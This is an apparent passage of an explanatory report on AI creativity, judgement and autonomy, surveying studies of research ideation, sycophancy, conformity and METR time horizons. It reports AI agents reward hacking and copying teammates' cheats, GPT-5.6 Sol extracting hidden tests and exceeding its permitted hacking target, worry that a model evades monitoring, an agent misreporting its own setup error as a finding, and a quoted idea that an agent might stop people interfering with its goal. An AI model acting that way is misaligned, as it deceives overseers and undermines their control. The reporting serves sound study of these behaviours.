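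In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned the proposals to 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

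An idea can look new because the people who realized it wouldn't work never wrote it down. Specialists have usually tried similar things, so they rule out many of these ideas before proposing anything. The AI lacked that experience, and the first study gave it credit for novelty when it proposed such ideas.

Other ideas look new because the reviewer doesn't know the earlier work they draw on. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for borrowed work in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts found that 24% paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgment. Ordinary reviewers, who assume that authors cite their sources, would probably have missed much of this. The study had no matching set of human proposals, so it doesn't show whether models borrow more often than people do.

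All these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are now far behind the best. Newer models also did badly in the tests of independent AI research described earlier. But nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with a model as strong as Astra, including blind reviews before and after carrying out the ideas, so the claim that models can't have good research ideas outside mathematics rests partly on outdated results.

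### How alike the ideas are

A group of scientists can make progress even if most of its members are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. Models are less useful for this because they tend to repeat the same ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct and the rest were near-duplicates.

Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) found similar results with standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people.

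This is what you would expect if developers train models on much the same text and then reward the answers most people prefer. The river is a good metaphor, and a rater who sees it once will probably like it. But a rater who sees only one answer can't tell that the same metaphor recurs across the 1,250 answers.

The sameness can spread to what people write with a model's help. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them using story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with those ideas more novel and enjoyable, but these stories were also more similar to each other.

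Newer models may still have a related weakness. When Epoch AI tested some on its board game in July 2026, they kept choosing similar decks. The game tests strategy rather than metaphor, so this doesn't show that the latest models would also write about rivers. But a lack of variety matters in both cases, because asking ten models is no better than asking one if they all make the same mistake.

### Why models do best where a computer can check the answer

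When a computer can check whether an idea works, it matters much less that most ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in ten is good. If a specialist needs 100 hours to test each idea, finding a good one takes about 1,000 hours of skilled labour on average. If a model needs three hours to attempt a proof and a computer can check the result, a success takes about 30 hours of computing. A model can therefore look much more inventive in fields where checking is automatic, even if its success rate is the same as elsewhere.

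Verifiers also let models practise on far more mathematics problems than people could mark, which may be why the same generation of models can be very good at proofs but poor at planning research. So success in mathematics doesn't show that a model would be equally inventive in a field such as history, where no program can check an interpretation.

Even in mathematics the check is incomplete. Three days after the October release, OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of the 722 papers and had withdrawn three because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of Lean proofs, pointed out that a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and some of the formal statements appeared to be weaker than those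 in the papers.

The model also failed on about nine problems in ten. Aaronson noted that the most famous questions in his field, including whether P equals NP, were missing from the list, "surely not for lack of trying". A verifier could have recognised a correct proof of any of them, so the limit must have been the model's ability to come up with a promising approach.

### Whether recombining old ideas counts

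Some people accept that models produce correct and surprising results but object that the models only recombine what others have done. The October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis supports this objection. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis keeps the important zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur, rather than putting them all on one line. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but it didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

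But people get much of their originality the same way. Charles Darwin took Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply and applied it to animals and plants. Natural selection is still considered an original idea, even though the ideas it combined were already in print. Dunn and his colleagues knew the ideas behind the quasi-Riemann proof better than almost anyone, but hadn't seen how to combine them.

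A case from biology shows both the strength of such work and how hard it is to assess. In 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist", which ran on Gemini 2.0, on the question of how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days the system ranked the team's answer first, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses. It later emerged that the system had been able to use an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

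The stronger form of the complaint is that models never produce a new concept that changes which questions people can ask, such as the idea of a field in physics. Boden called this transformational creativity and thought it much rarer than combining ideas or exploring within known rules. Demis Hassabis has suggested testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in the early twentieth century and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Very few physicists would have passed this test, so it is a stricter requirement for AGI than any definition based on an ordinary educated adult.

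The line between combining known ideas and creating a new concept is also less clear than this suggests. "Hadamard with a noise test" joins two things that every specialist knew, yet Moshkovitz's first impression was of something alien and completely new. Models can now originate ideas in mathematics, unless "originate" is defined so strictly that most mathematicians don't do it either. In other fields, the objection is mainly about the quality and variety of what models produce.

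The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows that a model can break a record without answering the question behind it. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. You can use some of its solutions in fractions to calculate others, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions you need to start with to get all the rest, apart from at most a finite number. High ranks are extremely rare. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that AI found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that the previous advance had taken people 18 years. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported in September that Claude beat the old record of 29 within days.

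A month later, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li regained the record with a curve of rank at least 32, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit or have a maximum. Even a long run of AI-assisted records can't settle that, because there might always be a curve of higher rank that nobody has found.

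## Testing whether a model has its own goals and judgement

Subhash Khot chose to ask about Unique Games in 2002, and OpenAI's model answered the question 24 years later because somebody gave it the problem. When people say that models can't think independently, some mean that a model only works on what people give it. Others mean that a model has no firm opinions and agrees with whoever argued last. A system could have either failing without the other, since an assistant might reject every suggestion and still never start a project of its own.

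### Means, subgoals and final goals

Suppose a town council asks an agent how to reduce road accidents. The agent chooses a means when it picks a program to sort the accident records. It chooses a subgoal when it decides to first find out why one junction is so dangerous. It would choose a final goal, something to pursue for its own sake, if it decided that air pollution mattered more and worked on that instead.

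Agents already choose methods and subgoals, with mixed results. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze, while the agents in InnovationEval pursued research ideas that mostly failed. In both cases, people set the final goal.

*Real AGI*, a 2024 forum post, says that fully general intelligence "almost requires" autonomy, because a system has to seek out the information it lacks. It defines autonomy as acting without close direction and pursuing explicit goals, including subgoals the system works out for itself. The post jokes that one useful subgoal is to make sure nobody interferes with the main goal. So a system could resist its owners even if they had chosen its final goal.

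In the 2022 post *autonomy*, the blogger nostalgebraist wanted a system's goals to be stable. A system that moves into a room that looks very different shouldn't infer that its task has changed. If it is playing a video game, it should be able to stop when something outside the game matters more. Neither post requires a system to choose its final goals, so a reliable employee who pursued only the employer's aims could meet both standards.

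### The argument that nothing matters to a model

The philosopher Anthony Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, accepts that computers are intelligent, in the sense that they can solve complex and demanding problems. But he argues that human minds work differently, because people are living bodies among other people, tools and customs. He told the University of Cincinnati, in a release that SciTechDaily republished, that this makes us care about our survival and our world. Models, he says, "don't give a damn". In his view, they aren't really in the world and don't care whether what they say is true.

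Chemero draws on the enactive tradition, which goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. The tradition's usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium must eat or die, so sugar is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. A model has no such needs, and its weights stay the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so a goal in its prompt belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

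Behaviour can show that a system pursues a goal without showing whose goal it is. If a chess program protects its king against every kind of attack, assuming it has this goal predicts its moves well. By that standard a thermostat also has a goal, but most people would say the goal belongs to whoever set the temperature.

Another reply is that training gives models lasting preferences, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that they didn't choose. If a preference isn't your own when something else gave it to you, then people have few preferences of their own either. This reply is stronger, and researchers can test part of it by checking whether a model's preferences stay the same across situations.

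General intelligence may also not require self-chosen goals. An accountant who would rather be doing something else can still do excellent work. None of the definitions of AGI compared earlier explicitly requires a system to choose its final goals, and neither does Chemero's definition of intelligence. The argument is therefore better as an account of how models differ from people than as a reason to deny that they could be AGI. It is also hard to test, because it partly depends on whether a model can feel anything.

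### Keeping a view under pressure

Judgement is easier to test than goals. A researcher asks a model a question, disagrees with the answer, and records whether the model changes it. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, models changed their answers on 56.5% of mathematics questions when the objection came after their answer and on 61.8% when it came before. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

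Results from sycophancy tests also depend on how the user's objection is worded. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's milder objections named a rival answer only when they came before the model's own answer. In tests on small open models, naming a rival answer made the models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When the early and late objections both named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

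*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with their reasoning switched off. A scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a debatable opinion three times. The table shows how often the models had adopted it by the end.

| What the user pushed | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a plain factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
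| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The models rarely gave up what they knew. On the harder puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer in only 3.5% of conversations if they could reliably solve the puzzle, but in 35.5% if they couldn't. A person who is stuck may also reasonably defer to somebody who sounds certain. When the researchers gave two of the models maximum reasoning, neither adopted a single wrong answer on the puzzles. (The result leaves out some of the largest puzzles, on which Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded its word limit.)

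The 77% for personal choices is harder to interpret because these questions have no correct answer, and a model that supports an adult's decision may simply be respecting it. But in 53 of the 303 conversations where models offered crisis resources, they also endorsed the user's choice, which a friend who suggested a crisis line probably would not do.

Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repetition, and 84% of the final concessions began right after the first push. A model that has resisted for a while can still give in, though. *SPINE* (2026) kept up the pressure for longer, and every model gave in more often as the number of turns increased.

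Changing an answer can also be a sign of good judgement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without one line of disagreement to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. If a test measured only how often answers changed, both models would be classed as sycophantic.

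The results on moral questions were less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, but called the act wrong after a user disagreed in one fairly confident sentence. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict on any of the moral questions after the same kind of opinion. The models most swayed by an opinion were often not the ones most swayed by a challenge that named no alternative. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38 points after an opinion but only 5 after a mild challenge.

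### Agreeing with a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after they had heard several actors give the same wrong answer. The correct answer was obvious, but people gave the actors' answer about 32% of the time.

Models conformed less in a similar test. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since most of these questions tested knowledge or logic, and a model doesn't have to face people in person after contradicting them.

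Both people and models conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. In a 1990 study, people conformed 58% of the time when the majority was from their own group and 8% when it was from another. The figures for models were 16.7% and 7.6%. Even a meaningless label such as "Group Blue" had an effect, which is hard to defend as good judgement because the label is not evidence of who is right.

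In Asch's study, people's conformity fell to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer, but the models' conformity barely changed when one member of the group did so. The models seem to have followed the majority without treating the dissenter's answer as a reason to check the majority's answer.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) used sentences with a missing word, because Asch's line task has no natural equivalent for a model. Six leading models answered each question 100 times, then answered it again after being told that other participants had all picked a particular word. With ten participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they often wrote it anyway. For words they had never written, the increase was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as their usual choice, 24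 if it kept only part of the sentence's meaning, and zero if it gave the sentence a very different meaning.

Several words can fit such a sentence, so changing to another good one is hardly a failure. The zero is more informative, because it shows that a unanimous group could shift the meaning of these models' answers somewhat but couldn't get them to accept a very different meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model a long way in small, plausible steps.

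### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so a weak commitment to the rules could spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

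When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. When that record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The agents that followed a teammate in cheating wrote their own code rather than pasting in the teammate's.

The word "accepted" may have suggested that the people in charge weren't serious about the rule. Vaid found some support for this. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause. But permission can't explain all the cheating, because 34% of agents cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The record also showed agents a way to pass a test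 that no honest program could pass.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the cheat had not been marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. When agents saw unlabelled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, two warnings reduced the number that cheated from 61 in 80 to two.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The cheating therefore looks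 more like a response to what was in the context window than a lasting change of goal.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So language models don't inevitably copy cheats, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task. Vaid also cites a study in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

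People also break rules more often after seeing others break them. But Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so we don't know how many programmers would have cheated in the same position.

### What models choose

Refusing to copy a cheat shows that an agent can follow someone else's rule. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that come from the models themselves. They made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. This is better evidence than asking a model what it likes, because the choice has a consequence.

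The models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The size of that effect implies that, other things being equal, they would choose a question without this problem over one with it about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question doesn't have to flatter the user.

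If these are real preferences, they should be consistent. A model that prefers sorting to translating, translating to writing and writing to sorting has no coherent ranking. More capable models had fewer of these circular preferences when choosing between questions. For work tasks, the trend was no longer statistically significant after Wang and colleagues removed models with a strong tendency to choose the first option or the second.

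*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models rarely made circular choices, this time in economic decisions. It distinguishes this coherence from ignoring details that shouldn't matter. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the effect of such details by giving 30 models choices between short-term and long-term rewards, then changing the labels, order or surrounding story. New labels had little effect on most models, at least on the clearer choices, but a new story shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points.

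People fail this test too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble when they read how many lives it would save. Only 22% preferred the same outcome when they read how many people would die. So a preference that changes with the wording can still be a preference, but it is a poor basis for a long-term goal.

Wang and colleagues also told the models that they had "free time" and could do what they liked. When asked to write, the models produced 400 essays, and the AI that sorted them labelled 336 as contemplative. Memory was the most common subject. When the models had internet access and a computer, their activities varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models had trouble with the tools and soon stopped.

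Wang and colleagues turned the models' free writing into questions, and the models preferred answering these to almost anything real people had asked. The free writing and the preference support each other, but a habit learned in training could explain both. The invitation to use free time was also an instruction, and a model trained on many people's reflections may have produced what people usually write in response to such an invitation. Sessions with tools lasted at most ten turns, which is too short to show whether a model would return to a project the next day.

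A goal should also affect how hard someone works. Someone who enjoys astronomy, for example, might finish a dull report faster if an evening with a telescope depended on it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. Those preferences apparently didn't motivate the models in the same way.

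### Whether developers could change this

A model does nothing until software sends it an input, but that is weak evidence that it couldn't act without instructions. A programmer could write a harness that starts an agent every morning and tells it to do as it likes. In 2022 nostalgebraist called the lack of autonomy in AI models "more like a category mistake than a flaw", because developers had not trained them for it and often ran them in ways that made it impossible. Developers now train agents for long tasks, but the agents still don't normally choose those tasks themselves.

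How firmly a model holds its position in an argument clearly depends on its training as well as its ability. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a disputed policy in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. A difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain that gap. *SPINE* found that models resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions, and suggests that this is because developers train them to refuse such requests but have no equivalent training for false assumptions.

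Sycophancy may not start with training on human feedback, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. One study found that large models already agreed with users before this training, while another found little or no such tendency in OpenAI's early models.

Developers want models to respond to objections in a way closer to how Sonnet 4.6 did on the arithmetic problems, by checking their work. A model that can't check an answer has little to go on except how confident the user sounds. Teaching models never to change their minds wouldn't solve the problem, because users are often right.

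There is much less evidence about final goals. A company that sells a model's work has little reason to build one with other goals, and good safety reasons not to. One reader of nostalgebraist's post thought that society should not pursue this kind of autonomy until it understands much better how to keep AI's goals compatible with ours. The lack of self-chosen goals in today's products is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could have them.

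A better test would give an agent a memory, a budget and several weeks without a task. Researchers could interrupt it with other work, see whether it returned to its earlier activity, and require it to give up part of its budget to continue. If it repeatedly returned and gave up the budget, even when its instructions were worded differently, it would be behaving as if it had a goal of its own, although Chemero could still say that nothing was at stake for it.

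## Testing how long and how reliably a model works alone

Autonomy here means finishing work without a person stepping in, whoever chose the work. Most people who use an agent want it to finish the jobs they give it, not choose its own goals. A decorator can ask what colour you want and still be working alone, but not if you have to come back every hour to point out patches they missed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

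The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.
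3. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer would, so somebody who already knew it would probably need less time.

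METR counts a task as long only if it is one connected piece of work. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you know what you have already tried.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, tested 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

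### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR estimated its horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. These two points are enough to draw the whole curve, which has the form

odds of success = (12 hours ÷ task length)ᵏ,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 12 hours the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. At 70 minutes the chance is 80%, so the odds are 4. Since 12 hours is about 10.3 times 70 minutes, *k* has to satisfy 10.3ᵏ = 4, which makes it about 0.59. For a 48-hour task, the odds are then (1/4)^0.59, or 0.44, and the chance of success is 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or about 30%.

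| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

This only illustrates how the curve works. METR had very few tasks as long as 48 hours, and even the 12-hour estimate is rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

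As tasks get longer, Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly than a simple model predicts. In that model, which the philosopher Toby Ord considered in 2025, an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time at 24 hours and only 6% of the time at 48. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours, much longer than the 70 minutes that METR estimated for Opus 4.6.

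One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding whether to use GPT-5, the kind of task would matter at least as much as its length.

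Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without reviewing it. Many jobs need higher reliability than that. A payroll clerk who was right 80% of the time would get one payslip in five wrong. The curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 95% horizon at about five minutes and its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but the curve isn't reliable at such high success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

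### Why the best models are hard to measure

Estimates of time horizons have become less precise as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, but there were still only 31 of these. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, the results don't show at what task length its success rate would start to fall.

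Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that point. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

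Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At $100 an hour, paying four people to do one 40-hour task would cost $16,000, and some of them might fail. METR therefore relies more on guesses about how long its longest tasks take people. As a result, both the model's success rate and the task's length are uncertain for the tasks that matter most.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is close to what the earlier estimate would suggest, since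 going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September means doubling about every four months.

By contrast, models fell short on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, was not surprised by these results.

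METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. If a model can do a week of programming but only ten minutes of some other work, no single figure adequately describes how long it can work alone.

### How cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026) had another problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its final submission. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

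METR got three very different horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of runs in which Sol cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeds honestly at three, fails honestly at three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR ignores those four tasks. Ignoring such tasks also discards data, which for Sol left METR with no results on several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

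Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for judging autonomy, because if a model writes a program that only fools the tests, someone still has to write one that works. But this could underestimate Sol's abilities, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

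METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the estimate even if the model and the tasks stayed the same.

Astra seems to behave better than Sol. OpenAI gave the models a difficult or impossible hacking task and tested whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra.

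These are OpenAI's own tests, and the improvement could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. METR had found it fairly reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so we can't yet rule out that Astra has learned to do this.

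### Office and computer work

OpenAI has published Astra's scores on tests that are closer to ordinary office work than METR's tasks. AutomationBench covers professional tasks, OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and Agents' Last Exam draws on many occupations.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 17.4% |
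| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench but still got less than half of the available marks. OpenAI reports the best score each of its models got at any level of reasoning effort, so an ordinary user might get worse results.

The OSWorld score is higher partly because it gives credit for unfinished work. An agent that completed seven of the ten steps in every task would score 70% without finishing a single task. The test also used only tasks that work without internet access, so Astra didn't have to deal with live websites. Speed improved more, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

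In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe testing models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff marked the results with the same criteria they would use for a colleague. The best models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average.

A 65% score is still a failure by this standard, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The score also overstates how close the models were to doing the job, because they tended to meet the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

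In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher could easily have set the wrong limit too, but would probably have become suspicious when so many answers were blank. Fable 5.1 had a different weakness. Given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, it produced a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read.

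The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. In an earlier trial, in February 2026, AI failed every task that one of Epoch AI's researchers gave it.

Newer models had not closed the gap by November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models that attempted Epoch AI's tasks met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

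Model rankings also change with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering, so a company that chose a model by its total score could get the wrong one for its programmers.

Paid freelance work is even harder for AI agents. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, consists of 240 projects from 23 fields that freelancers had already completed for clients. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

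Those agents are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what Astra can do. In 45.6% of the failed projects the work was below professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. A client would notice a missing file at once, but might need an expert to spot a poor architectural drawing.

### Agents that run shops

Running a shop is a good test of autonomy because the work is continuous and mistakes cost money. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, describes how the shop lost money.

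A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

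Each of these decisions is easy on its own. The same model would surely say yes if you asked it whether to sell a $15 item for $100. But it struggled to apply such knowledge without a prompt, week after week, while friendly customers asked for favours. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the mistakes, and in December 2025 it reported that a later version with newer models was mostly profitable. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer.

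Despite the improvement, determined customers could still exploit the agent. When The Wall Street Journal put a version in its newsroom that month, reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

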